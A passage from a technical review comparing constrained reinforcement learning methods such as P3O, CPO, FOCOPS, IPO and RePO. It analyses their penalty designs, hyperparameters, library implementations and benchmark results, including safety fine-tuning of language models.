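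With t = 20 and the trust region in place, IPO's step in the running example is (−0.057, 0.065). It raises reward by 0.073 and uses 0.008 of the 0.05 cost margin. With t = 100, reward rises by 0.110 and cost by 0.041. CPO and P3O gain 0.12 in reward, so the barrier reduces the gain by 0.047 at t = 20 and 0.010 at t = 100. Both reductions are just within Liu and colleagues' bound of m/t for m constraints. Their proof has the same gap as P3O's, because it infers from a zero gradient that the policy optimises the Lagrangian.

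The logarithm is undefined for a policy over its limit, so IPO has to start from a feasible one. In the IPO paper's Point-Gather task, a random policy hit about 0.8 bombs per run, but the limit in the main experiment was 0.1. The published algorithm includes no step for getting below the limit first. Zhang and colleagues give the need for a feasible start as a reason to prefer the hinge, along with the risk of numerical trouble as the penalty goes to infinity.

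IPO nevertheless did well in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Over ten seeds on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and a half-cheetah with a speed limit, it reached higher reward than CPO at lower cost, though CPO converged faster. When they relaxed the Point-Gather limit to 1, both methods reached about the same reward as their unconstrained counterparts, but CPO's cost rose to about 1 while IPO's fell to about 0.25. A hinge penalty would not have encouraged a cost so far below the limit, since it is zero everywhere below it. IPO also satisfied two limits at once in three variants of Point-Gather that added a second kind of object with its own cost.

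Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise called IP3O, which keeps the hinge above the limit but replaces the flat part below it with α(exp(e/α) − 1). The penalty's slope is κ at the limit and decreases smoothly as the margin grows, so the policy has some incentive to stay well below the limit. Training can also start from an infeasible policy without difficulty.

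However, the smooth curve makes the penalty inexact. Hazra and colleagues claim in a theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the multiplier, but in the running example with κ = 2, IP3O stops short of the limit. With α = 0.05, its step gains about 0.09 in reward instead of 0.12. With α = 1, the step lowers reward by 0.11, because the penalty barely fades over the distances involved and acts like a fixed weight on cost. The right α therefore depends on the scale of the cost. Hazra and colleagues also derive an error bound with a term for this bias, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem.

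Other methods change the penalty's weight. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) uses a learned network to generate the penalty and states the exactness condition with a strict inequality. *CSPO* combines a squared hinge with a learned multiplier, which keeps pushing the policy at the limit, where the squared hinge's gradient is zero. It divides the squared term by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction is smaller when the constraint is steeper. For the policy that is 0.05 over its limit in the running example, the shortest correction in parameter space is (−0.025, −0.025), and the squared term moves the policy a chosen fraction of that step.

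### The 2022 experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks, AntCircle and PointGather, each with a single limit, using five seeds and 10 million steps each. The tasks are versions of the circle and gathering tasks from the CPO paper. This version of the gathering task also subtracts 1 point from the reward when the agent hits a bomb, so the reward discourages hitting bombs even in unconstrained PPO. Each batch held 30 full-length runs. The table shows means with 95% confidence intervals.

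| Task (limit) | | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle (50) | Reward | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 232.1 ± 19.9 |
| | Cost | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 34.5 ± 11.2 |
| PointGather (0.5) | Reward | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 3.14 ± 0.79 |
| | Cost | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O had the highest average reward on both tasks. On AntCircle, its reward was 18% higher than CPO's, 34% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and 9% higher than FOCOPS's. On PointGather, the gains over the same baselines were 47%, 31% and 46%. The paper gives the AntCircle gains as 15%, 24% and 9% because it calculates them relative to P3O's score instead of the baseline's, which is the usual method.

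The comparison with FOCOPS on AntCircle is inconclusive because the two confidence intervals overlap. The result on PointGather is much clearer, as P3O's interval for reward lies above all the others and its cost equals that of FOCOPS. P3O's average cost there was 0.51, over the limit of 0.5. The excess is well within the margin of error, but the result doesn't support the paper's description of P3O as satisfying a hard constraint.

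Part of P3O's advantage on AntCircle comes from using more of the permitted cost. FOCOPS left about 31% of the limit unused and PPO-Lagrangian 45%. Both started with a multiplier of 1, which can take a long time to fall if it is too high. In its original paper, FOCOPS's cost came within 0.1 of the same limit on a similar ant task, so its low cost here may reflect the settings more than the method. When Zhang and colleagues varied the limit on AntCircle, P3O's cost settled close to each new value.

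CPO exceeded the limit on both tasks and on a navigation task, PointGoal, where doing so gave it a high return. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CPO's Taylor approximations caused the violations. They did not test this explanation separately, for instance with a smaller trust region.

A further navigation task had two limits, 25 for entering hazard areas and 20 for hitting pillars. At the start of training, the robot often entered hazards but rarely reached a pillar. As it learned to move faster, hitting pillars became a problem too. With a penalty on hazards alone, P3O met that limit but not the one for pillars, and the reverse happened with a penalty on pillars alone. With both hinge penalties it met both limits, but its return was lower. This confirms that adding hinges works when one limit is violated from the start and another becomes a problem later. P3O was compared only with unconstrained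 PPO, so the task does not show whether it handles two limits better than CPO or FOCOPS.

In the last experiment, three agents had to reach three destinations with at most 0.5 collisions on average. One version trained each agent separately on its own observations and improved the total reward while keeping collisions within the limit. Another version, whose critics received all three agents' observations during training, earned more reward and met the limit more strictly. The only baseline was again an unconstrained algorithm, a multi-agent form of PPO.

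### Hinge penalties for language models

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers who fine-tune large models under constraints commonly set the penalty weights by hand and keep them fixed. A hinge penalty is an obvious alternative, but its effect depends on whether it applies to the average cost or to the cost of each response.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation, because a very cautious answer to one prompt offsets a harmful answer to another. Suppose a response counts as safe if its cost is at most 0, and a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, so P3O's hinge would be inactive even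 though the second response is unsafe.

Their method, RePO, moves the hinge inside the average:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − κ max(0, C(x, y)) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the example, the average hinge is 2.5, so the unsafe response incurs a penalty and the safe one earns no credit. After each batch, κ rises in proportion to the average hinge, up to a maximum. It never falls, because the average hinge cannot be negative.

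Because RePO applies the hinge to each response, for any fixed κ it is ordinary training with the reward r − κ max(0, C), and the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r − κ max(0, C))/λ). An unsafe response becomes rarer as κ grows, but its probability reaches zero only as κ goes to infinity. P3O's guarantee of an exact solution at finite κ does not apply to RePO, because the theorem requires a policy strictly within the limit and no policy can have an average hinge below zero. Peng and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to the strict one when κ can grow without bound, but the practical algorithm caps κ.

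That algorithm splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses contribute only their reward term, while unsafe ones contribute the reward term minus κ times the cost term, divided by 1 + κ to keep the scale steady. As printed, the formula wrongly clips the cost term with a minimum where P3O uses a maximum. As a result, the clipping does not limit changes that lower cost, and it removes the gradient that would reverse some changes that raise it.

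Peng and colleagues trained two models and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. Safe RLHF learns a multiplier for the average cost, while SACPO trains on preferences for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

| Model | Method | Safe responses (cost model) | Safe responses (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
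| | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before training | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO produced the most safe responses in every comparison without reducing average helpfulness. The cost model's percentages are probably too favourable, because the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4 rated about 30% of RePO's responses unsafe. The paper treats the hinge as the only difference between RePO and Safe RLHF, but RePO also uses a weight that never decreases and scales its loss differently.

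Pandit and colleagues instead apply the hinge to the average, as in P3O. They criticise Safe RLHF because its guarantee covers only the average, but acknowledge that their own has the same limitation. They argue that enforcing safety for every response would make the optimisation brittle. They also replace the Safe RLHF cost model, which learns partly from comparisons between responses and so can rate a harmless response as unsafe merely because the alternative was safer. Their replacement learns from 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe.

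Human judges compared the resulting models on 1,172 prompts. They preferred the hinge-trained model to Safe RLHF in 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, with ties counting as half. Against SACPO, the figures were 60% and 52%. The abstract's figure of about 60% on both measures combines the helpfulness result against SACPO with the harmlessness result against Safe RLHF. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, the new cost model rated 106 of the hinge-trained model's responses as safe, against 22 for Safe RLHF. But the same cost model had also guided the training. Since the penalty and the cost model changed together, these results do not isolate the hinge's contribution.

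More recent work suggests that a heavier penalty on the average does little to prevent the worst responses. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers without reinforcement learning, *Every Sample Counts* (2026) found that raising a fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but not large ones. Tightening the limit on the average also left a long tail of large violations. Separate constraints for each sample, with some slack, produced far fewer large violations, and achieved a better average objective in all three settings tested.

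*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* returns to learned multipliers and identifies a problem that also affects fixed penalties. Its training method samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. If a developer combines reward and cost before this step, a large weight on cost also raises the standard deviation, so the division cancels much of the intended increase and mainly shrinks the reward signal. The paper recommends normalising reward and cost separately before combining them, as P3O does.

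## What each method must learn, store and tune

In the P3O paper, Zhang and colleagues object that FOCOPS has "more auxiliary variables to learn" than their own method. Whether this matters depends on what counts as a variable. All four methods train neural networks, which need memory and data. A method may also learn single numbers and carry them from one update to the next, though they can be out of date, or recompute such numbers from each batch, which makes them subject to all the noise in that batch. Every method also has settings that the user chooses by hand, and finding good values takes trial runs.

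In the table, m is the number of constraints.

| | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned networks | policy, reward critic, m cost critics | same | same | same |
| Learned numbers carried over | none | none | m multipliers ν | none |
| Recomputed from each batch | m excesses c, H⁻¹g, m vectors H⁻¹b, λ, m multipliers ν | m excesses c, H⁻¹g, m corrections (with H⁻¹b for KL projection) | m excesses c | m excesses c |
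| Set by hand for the constraints | m limits d | m limits d, type of projection | m limits d; start, learning rate and cap (ν_max) for ν | m limits d; κ, or its start, growth rate and maximum |
| Set by hand for the step | δ, damping, solver iterations, line-search settings | δ, damping, solver iterations | λ, δ, policy learning rate, number of passes | clipping range, δ, policy learning rate, number of passes |

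Like CPO, PCPO computes a multiplier, in its case for the projection, and discards it after the update. P3O may carry κ over between updates if κ follows a schedule, but κ isn't learned because the schedule doesn't depend on the data. CPO's optional risk predictor would add one more network.

Each new constraint adds a limit and a cost critic to every method. FOCOPS also adds another multiplier ν, which can share the existing settings or have its own. P3O adds another hinge term with the same κ, which must exceed the largest multiplier across all constraints. If the optimal multipliers for two constraints were 0.5 and 15, κ would have to be above 15, more than 30 times the smaller multiplier.

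### One number against a network

FOCOPS and P3O both train one cost critic for each constraint, and FOCOPS also learns one additional number per constraint. In the ant circle task, each observation contains 113 numbers, so a critic with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size Zhang and colleagues used for FOCOPS, has 11,521 parameters. The P3O experiments used layers of 255 units, which raises the count to 94,606. If all the costs shared a single critic with several outputs, each additional output on the smaller network would still add 65 parameters.

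Both methods store much more than this between updates. The FOCOPS code normalises observations with a running mean and standard deviation, which are 226 numbers for this ant. The P3O paper suggests the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every policy parameter, or about 193,000 numbers in total for a policy with 255-unit layers. CPO and PCPO compute their policy step directly, so they don't need Adam's averages.

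The objection is literally correct, but the difference is one number per constraint. The P3O paper adds that FOCOPS's analytical solution gets harder with more constraints. That is true of the exact dual problem, which has m + 1 variables and needs the normalising term Z(s), but the practical algorithm never solves this problem. For each constraint, it adjusts ν using that constraint's own excess over its limit and subtracts one more ν-weighted cost advantage from the reward advantage.

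P3O needs fewer settings than FOCOPS. The P3O paper claims to add only one, the penalty factor κ, which is true if κ is fixed, but a schedule for κ needs three. FOCOPS needs three for ν, plus the temperature λ. CPO needs fewer than either. Apart from the limit and the cost critic, it adds no settings to TRPO, because it calculates its multipliers.

### The values that papers use

The next table compares settings from the FOCOPS paper, the P3O paper and *CSPO*. A dash means the paper does not list the value or did not run the method.

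| Method | Setting | FOCOPS paper | P3O paper | CSPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | δ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Damping | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Conjugate gradient iterations | 10 | – | 15 |
| | Line-search attempts | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| FOCOPS | δ | 0.02 (circle: 0.04) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | λ | 1.5 (circle: 1.0) | 1.5 | – |
| | Starting ν | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Learning rate for ν | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
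| | ν_max | 2 | – | – |
| P3O | κ | – | 20 | 20 |
| | Clipping range | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | δ | – | 0.01 | 0.02 |

*CSPO* gives PCPO the same settings as CPO, including a line search that the original PCPO does not have. It also lists a clipping range for FOCOPS, whose published loss has no clipping.

In the P3O paper's ant circle task, FOCOPS ran with different settings from those the FOCOPS paper used for a very similar task. The trust region δ was 0.01 instead of 0.04, the temperature was 1.5 instead of 1.0, and the multiplier started at 1 instead of 0. P3O beat FOCOPS by 9% with overlapping confidence intervals, so better settings for FOCOPS could plausibly have eliminated that difference.

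All three papers use a learning rate of 0.01 for ν, but ν doesn't change at the same speed in all of them, because FOCOPS updates it once per batch and batch sizes differ. If a policy stays 10 over its limit, ν rises by 0.1 per batch, so it takes ten batches to rise by 1. That is about 20,000 steps with the 2,048-step batches of the speed-limit experiments and 200,000 with the 20,000-step batches of *CSPO*. Changing the batch size is therefore a reason to reconsider the learning rate.

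The FOCOPS experiments also reduced every learning rate linearly to zero over training, except the one for the multiplier ν. Convergence theory for primal-dual methods requires the policy to change much faster than the multiplier, but here the policy's learning rate falls relative to the multiplier's as training goes on. The effect is probably mild, since a policy that barely changes can't respond much to swings in ν.

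### How much the settings matter

The FOCOPS paper calls the method largely insensitive to λ and ν_max. The P3O paper says that λ has a great effect on FOCOPS's final performance, but gives no measurements for different values of λ. The FOCOPS appendix reports results for ten values of λ on the six speed-limit tasks, with a million steps per run. The scores below are fractions of what unconstrained PPO reached, so the cost limit is at about 0.5.

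| λ | Reward, all six tasks | Reward, walker | Reward, humanoid | Cost, all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 3.0 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 5.0 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The FOCOPS paper reports that other values of λ perform 7.4% worse on average than 1.5, but that average depends on which values the sweep included. Between 1 and 3 the loss is at most about 4%, while at 0.1 it is 27%, and the walker loses half its reward. A user who stays near 1.5 will probably see little difference, but one who doesn't know the right order of magnitude for an unfamiliar task could lose a lot of performance.

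The last column matters more for safety, and it shows that average cost hardly changes across a fiftyfold range of the temperature λ. A poorly chosen λ therefore lowers reward but doesn't push cost over the limit. This makes sense because λ controls how far the policy moves, while ν controls the balance between reward and cost.

The paper reports that removing the cap ν_max lowers performance by only 0.3%. (The rounded figures in the appendix suggest about 1%, which is within the noise, since the swimmer scores 0.37 in one sweep and 0.35 in another with the same settings.) But the cap affects training only if ν reaches it. For the ant, half-cheetah, hopper and humanoid, the rewards with caps of 5, 10 and infinity are identical to two decimals, which suggests that ν never went above 5. The test therefore provides little evidence about tasks that need a high ν.

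Lowering the cap is riskier. With ν_max at 1 instead of 2, average reward was slightly higher, at 0.74, but the half-cheetah's cost rose from 0.47 to 0.61 and the swimmer's from 0.51 to 0.62. Those two tasks apparently needed a ν above 1, which the lower cap didn't allow.

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts ν by nearly the same rule as FOCOPS but depended more on the cap. Its average reward was 0.66 with a cap of 1 and 0.55 with none. The reason for this greater dependence is unclear. FOCOPS limits the size of each update, which restricts the damage that a temporarily excessive ν can do, but TRPO-Lagrangian has a trust region too, and its reward fell from 0.61 to 0.48 without the cap.

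There is less evidence on κ, and the stable results in the P3O paper depend on normalised advantages. The FOCOPS experiments also normalised advantages, which puts ν and κ on the same scale. If values of ν below 5 were enough on most of the speed-limit tasks, a κ of 20 is well above what tasks like these need, and moderate changes to it should make little difference. By contrast, *CSPO* states that penalty factors need careful tuning, but all its P3O runs used a κ of 20.

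In FOCOPS, the starting value and learning rate for ν are a more serious concern than λ or the cap. The P3O paper warns that poor choices can be catastrophic for both FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian. *CSPO* tested this for PPO-Lagrangian. A high starting value often made the policy too cautious, a low one could lead to long violations or swings in cost, and the learning rate affected the size of the swings. *CSPO* did not test FOCOPS this way, but FOCOPS updates ν by nearly the same rule.

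*CSPO* also measured how long each method took to get back under the limit after a violation. FOCOPS took longer than PPO-Lagrangian on six of nine tasks. On the point robot's goal task, FOCOPS needed 21 epochs on average and PPO-Lagrangian needed 7, with wide variation between seeds. Part of the difference may be due to the multiplier's learning rate, which was 0.035 in PPO-Lagrangian, 3.5 times the rate in FOCOPS.

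None of these tests varied the cost critic, the largest component that a constraint adds. The FOCOPS paper trained it differently for each method, with 80 iterations per batch for CPO and up to 320 minibatch steps for FOCOPS. Errors in the critic affect the cost advantages in all four methods, but the sensitivity results don't measure this effect.

### What the code stores

Current libraries treat FOCOPS's ν as a learned quantity. In OmniSafe, FOCOPS creates a multiplier object at startup and logs the multiplier's value during training. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* page, this object takes the cost limit, a starting value, a learning rate, an optimiser and a cap that is off by default.

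The choice of optimiser can change the update rule. Suppose ν is 1, its learning rate is 0.01 and the policy stays 15 below its cost limit. The rule in the FOCOPS paper lowers ν by 0.15 per update, so ν reaches zero after seven updates. Adam rescales its steps and would lower ν by about 0.01 per update, so ν would take about 100 updates to reach zero. A learning rate copied from the paper can therefore behave very differently in a library that uses Adam.

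The parameter names are also easy to confuse. The FOCOPS paper uses λ for the temperature and ν for the multiplier, but OmniSafe's *First Order Algorithms* page uses λ for the multiplier and η for the temperature. FSRL calls the multiplier nu and the temperature tem_lambda. FSRL's defaults for the learning rate of ν, the cap on ν and δ match the paper, but its default temperature is 0.95 instead of 1.5.

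The example code on SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* page combines the two advantages as A − νA_C and then divides by 1 + ν, so that a large ν doesn't inflate the update. The division is harmless in PPO-Lagrangian, but in FOCOPS it would multiply the effective temperature by 1 + ν. At ν = 2, a λ of 1.5 would act like 4.5, in the range where reward began to fall in the λ sweep.

### Is FOCOPS primal or primal-dual?

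The P3O paper lists FOCOPS with CPO and PCPO as primal solutions, while *CSPO* puts FOCOPS among Lagrangian and primal-dual methods. The FOCOPS paper describes its approach as primal-dual and its rule for ν as based on primal-dual gradient methods.

In practice, FOCOPS is a primal-dual method, because it learns ν by gradient steps and carries it over from one update to the next. CPO, PCPO and P3O don't do this. FSRL has a switch that turns off the automatic adjustment of ν, which would leave FOCOPS with a fixed linear penalty on cost. The derivation of FOCOPS would count as primal in the loose sense that also covers CPO, because it solves for both multipliers afresh at every update and the resulting policy satisfies the surrogate constraint.

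OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page lists FOCOPS and P3O as first-order methods and CPO and PCPO as second-order. This grouping is useful for estimating computation, but it puts FOCOPS, which learns a multiplier, with P3O, which does not. SafePO describes FOCOPS as a balance between PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which is closer to how it works.

Whether a method learns a multiplier affects how a user troubleshoots it. If the cost in FOCOPS swings around the limit, the first thing to check is the curve of its multiplier, ν. The controllers that Stooke and colleagues developed for learned multipliers could replace the update rule for ν. CPO has no learned multiplier to control, and the likely causes of a persistent violation are the cost estimates, the linearisation or δ. A saved FOCOPS run also has to include ν, or training will resume with the wrong multiplier.

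The difference is clearest when the limit changes during training. Suppose a user tightens it by 10, and the correct constraint multiplier rises from 0.5 to 1.5. CPO calculates a new multiplier from the next batch, and P3O's hinge becomes active in the next update. FOCOPS, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises its multiplier ν by 0.1 in the first update and by less as the violation shrinks, so it needs more than ten batches to reach 1.5.

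## What independent benchmarks show

The FOCOPS and P3O papers both report results on the ant circle task with a cost limit of 50 and 10 million training steps, but the scores differ widely.

| Method | Reward in FOCOPS paper | Reward in P3O paper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 966 | 232 | 4.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 637 | 190 | 3.4 |
| CPO | 391 | 214 | 1.8 |

Even the order changes, with CPO last in the FOCOPS paper and PPO-Lagrangian last of these three in the P3O paper. Training length was the same, so it can't be the reason. A different run length or reward scale, the simplest explanation, would change all three scores by roughly the same factor, and that wouldn't explain the change in order. A different run length would also make the limit more or less strict. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 50 allows one step in ten outside the strip in a 500-step run, but one in twenty in a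 1,000-step run.

The settings explain some of the pattern. The P3O paper used a smaller trust region and a higher starting multiplier for FOCOPS than the FOCOPS paper did. In the P3O paper's tests, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian both ended far below the cost limit and lost much more reward than CPO, which has no learned multiplier. CPO's lead over PPO-Lagrangian is weak evidence, because their confidence intervals overlap and CPO exceeded the limit.

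The ranking is different again in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used a third, redesigned version of the ant circle task with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 74.3 at a cost of 63.9, CPO earned 43.7 at a cost of 26.8, and FOCOPS earned only 2.3 at a cost of 30.5.

### The same algorithm in different code

Ji and colleagues also compared their own library, SafePO, with older code on the same tasks. The table shows their results for CPO. Reward is a percentage of unconstrained PPO's reward, and cost is a multiple of the cost limit.

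| Task | SafePO | Safety-starter-agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, speed limit | 71% / 0.01 | 5% / 0.19 | 36% / 0.83 |
| Ant, speed limit | 52% / 0.56 | 31% / 0.93 | 40% / 1.09 |
| Point robot, goal | 78% / 1.10 | 81% / 1.99 | 28% / 2.05 |
| Point robot, button | 12% / 1.61 | 70% / 3.01 | 3% / 3.25 |

CPO's reward on the humanoid task differs by a factor of 14 between libraries, a larger gap than any between the results in the FOCOPS and P3O papers. The choice of library can also reverse a ranking. On the button task, CPO's reward was four times PPO-Lagrangian's in Safety-starter-agents but about half of PPO-Lagrangian's in SafePO.

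FOCOPS's results differed just as much between implementations. On a button task with a car, its original code earned 53% of PPO's reward at six times the cost limit, while SafePO's version earned 4% at 1.2 times the limit. However, the original code met the cost limit on all six speed-limit tasks.

Scores also depend on the simulator. Ji and colleagues based Safety-Gymnasium on an earlier benchmark, Safety Gym, but replaced its outdated interface to the physics engine and adjusted the point and car robots to stop them shaking. Scores for "PointGoal" in the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

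### Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO

Ji and colleagues' main single-agent comparison covers 40 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. It includes CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS but not P3O. Each batch held 20,000 steps, and each score comes from ten evaluation runs with several seeds. The table gives reward, then cost, for all six speed-limit tasks and some navigation tasks.

| Task | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS |
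|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,117 / 14.1 | 2,276 / 10.2 | 3,291 / 15.1 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,738 / 5.7 | 1,744 / 15.6 | 2,873 / 2.9 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,713 / 12.1 | 1,520 / 12.8 | 1,539 / 7.4 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,486 / 0.2 | 5,864 / 0.2 | 6,503 / 23.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 61.5 / 20.5 | 60.5 / 17.3 | 55.9 / 32.6 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,441 / 20.2 | 1,698 / 17.7 | 3,116 / 3.9 |
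| Point, goal | 20.5 / 27.4 | 18.8 / 20.5 | 14.8 / 33.0 |
| Point, button | 3.2 / 40.2 | 2.2 / 54.7 | 6.6 / 38.3 |
| Point, circle | 92.1 / 43.5 | 72.8 / 56.5 | 46.1 / 22.4 |
| Car, goal | 26.2 / 40.7 | 20.6 / 35.4 | 17.6 / 23.2 |
| Car, button | 1.3 / 43.7 | 0.3 / 47.6 | 0.6 / 30.2 |
| Racecar, goal | 13.3 / 64.5 | 3.7 / 5.9 | 3.5 / 15.4 |
| Dog, circle | 27.7 / 30.6 | 12.9 / 13.7 | 30.3 / 112.2 |

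The paper describes all the safe methods as meeting the cost limit on the speed-limit tasks, but FOCOPS exceeded it on the swimmer. Navigation was much harder, with CPO meeting the limit on 15 of the 40 tasks, PCPO on 17, FOCOPS on 16 and PPO-Lagrangian on 25. On the harder goal task with the dog robot, all four methods had a cost of zero because they hardly attempted the task, and they earned rewards below 0.1, compared with 42 for unconstrained PPO.

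SafePO's documentation describes CPO as steadier than methods with a learned multiplier but more likely to exceed the limit. Both can be true because a policy that stays close to the limit can often be slightly over it, while PPO-Lagrangian's wider swings include long periods well below it. The documentation also describes PCPO as close to CPO, but in the table PCPO's reward is 27% lower on the ant and 36% lower on the half-cheetah.

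### OmniSafe

Of the three benchmarks, only OmniSafe includes all four methods. It trained them for 10 million steps on 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its benchmark script lists five seeds. The table again gives reward and then cost. The numbers 1 and 2 mark the easier and harder versions of a navigation task.

| Task | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,099 / 14.1 | 2,257 / 10.4 | 3,184 / 14.8 | 2,637 / 20.7 |
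| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,786 / 4.7 | 1,678 / 19.1 | 2,965 / 2.4 | 2,118 / 27.6 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,714 / 13.4 | 1,551 / 15.5 | 1,438 / 10.1 | 1,232 / 16.3 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,465 / 0.2 | 5,852 / 0.2 | 6,489 / 13.9 | 6,342 / 126.4 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 65.3 / 18.2 | 54.4 / 17.3 | 53.9 / 29.8 | 38.0 / 18.4 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,075 / 21.9 | 1,803 / 18.8 | 3,117 / 8.8 | 2,714 / 20.5 |
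| Car, goal 1 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 21.6 / 38.4 | 15.2 / 31.7 | −1.1 / 50.6 |
| Car, goal 2 | 3.6 / 32.7 | 1.6 / 48.1 | 2.1 / 31.6 | −0.1 / 43.9 |
| Car, button 1 | 0.8 / 37.9 | 0.4 / 40.5 | 0.2 / 31.8 | −2.1 / 43.8 |
| Car, button 2 | 0.2 / 48.6 | 0.7 / 49.7 | 1.1 / 46.8 | 0.1 / 85.9 |
| Point, goal 1 | 20.5 / 28.8 | 18.6 / 23.0 | 15.0 / 33.7 | 1.6 / 31.1 |
| Point, goal 2 | 2.5 / 40.8 | 1.1 / 51.9 | 2.2 / 37.9 | 0.3 / 65.8 |
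| Point, button 1 | 4.0 / 40.0 | 2.7 / 49.4 | 5.9 / 38.2 | −0.3 / 52.9 |
| Point, button 2 | 5.1 / 48.9 | 1.1 / 41.1 | 2.4 / 17.9 | 0.3 / 28.5 |

CPO and P3O exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks, while PCPO and FOCOPS each met it on one.

These results agree closely with SafePO's. For example, CPO scored 1,714 on the hopper in one and 1,713 in the other. But the two libraries share several developers, including Ji, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. The benchmarks are independent of the four methods compared here but not of CUP, because Ji also co-wrote the CUP paper.

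P3O's results are the most puzzling. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which examines four tasks, classes P3O and PCPO as "conservative", with lower rewards and lower costs than the "radical" CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. In the table above, P3O did earn less reward than CPO on 13 of 14 tasks, but it had higher costs than CPO on 12 and higher costs than PPO-Lagrangian on 11.

The case study uses data from every run during training, while the table shows how the policies performed afterwards. A method could avoid large violations throughout training and still end with an unsafe policy. The case study also leaves out results more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes the most extreme violations. The case study covers only four tasks, and P3O may happen to do better on those.

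The spread of P3O's results also suggests that a few bad runs largely determined its averages. On the easier car goal task, its cost averaged 50.6 with a standard deviation of 99.2. A cost of about 245 in one run out of five and zero in the rest would produce roughly those figures. A method with that pattern would look cautious in most runs but be dangerous.

### GUARD

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark from a different group with its own code. It has 72 test suites covering eight robots, including a drone and two robot arms. The robots have to reach goals, push a ball, chase targets or defend an area, while avoiding hazards that stay still or "ghosts" that move towards them. GUARD includes two of the four methods compared here, CPO and PCPO. Every algorithm is built on TRPO and uses the same network size, and the cost limit is zero.

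CPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO on every type of task, but it had trouble learning a safe policy for chasing targets. PCPO did worse on both reward and safety, especially on chasing and defending tasks. Neither method reached zero violations. As the robots became more complex, CPO and PCPO generally kept their rewards high but became less safe.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what PCPO's projection adds to CPO on goal tasks with eight hazards. The projection made the drone much safer but lowered its reward. With other robots it often made behaviour slightly less safe, and with the six-joint arm it lowered reward without improving safety. The limit was zero, so PCPO's fast recovery should have been especially useful. These results are therefore evidence against the idea that fast recovery makes PCPO safer in general.

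The zero limit is less fair to IPO. Costs in these tasks can't be negative, so no policy can have a cost below the limit, and IPO's logarithmic barrier is undefined for every policy. IPO performed worst among the methods that Zhao and colleagues group as Lagrangian, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform with a positive limit.

### Baselines in papers that propose a new method

Researchers who introduce a new method have an incentive to tune it more carefully than the older methods they compare it with. They have less reason to favour one older method over another, so the ranking of the older methods is more trustworthy than the new method's lead.

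In the C-TRPO experiments of Milosevic and colleagues, CPO had a high return but finished above the cost limit. FOCOPS also earned high reward but accumulated a lot of constraint violation during training. PCPO accumulated about as much violation as C-TRPO. P3O had low violation and low reward, and its final cost was well below the limit, which agrees with OmniSafe's case study but not with its table.

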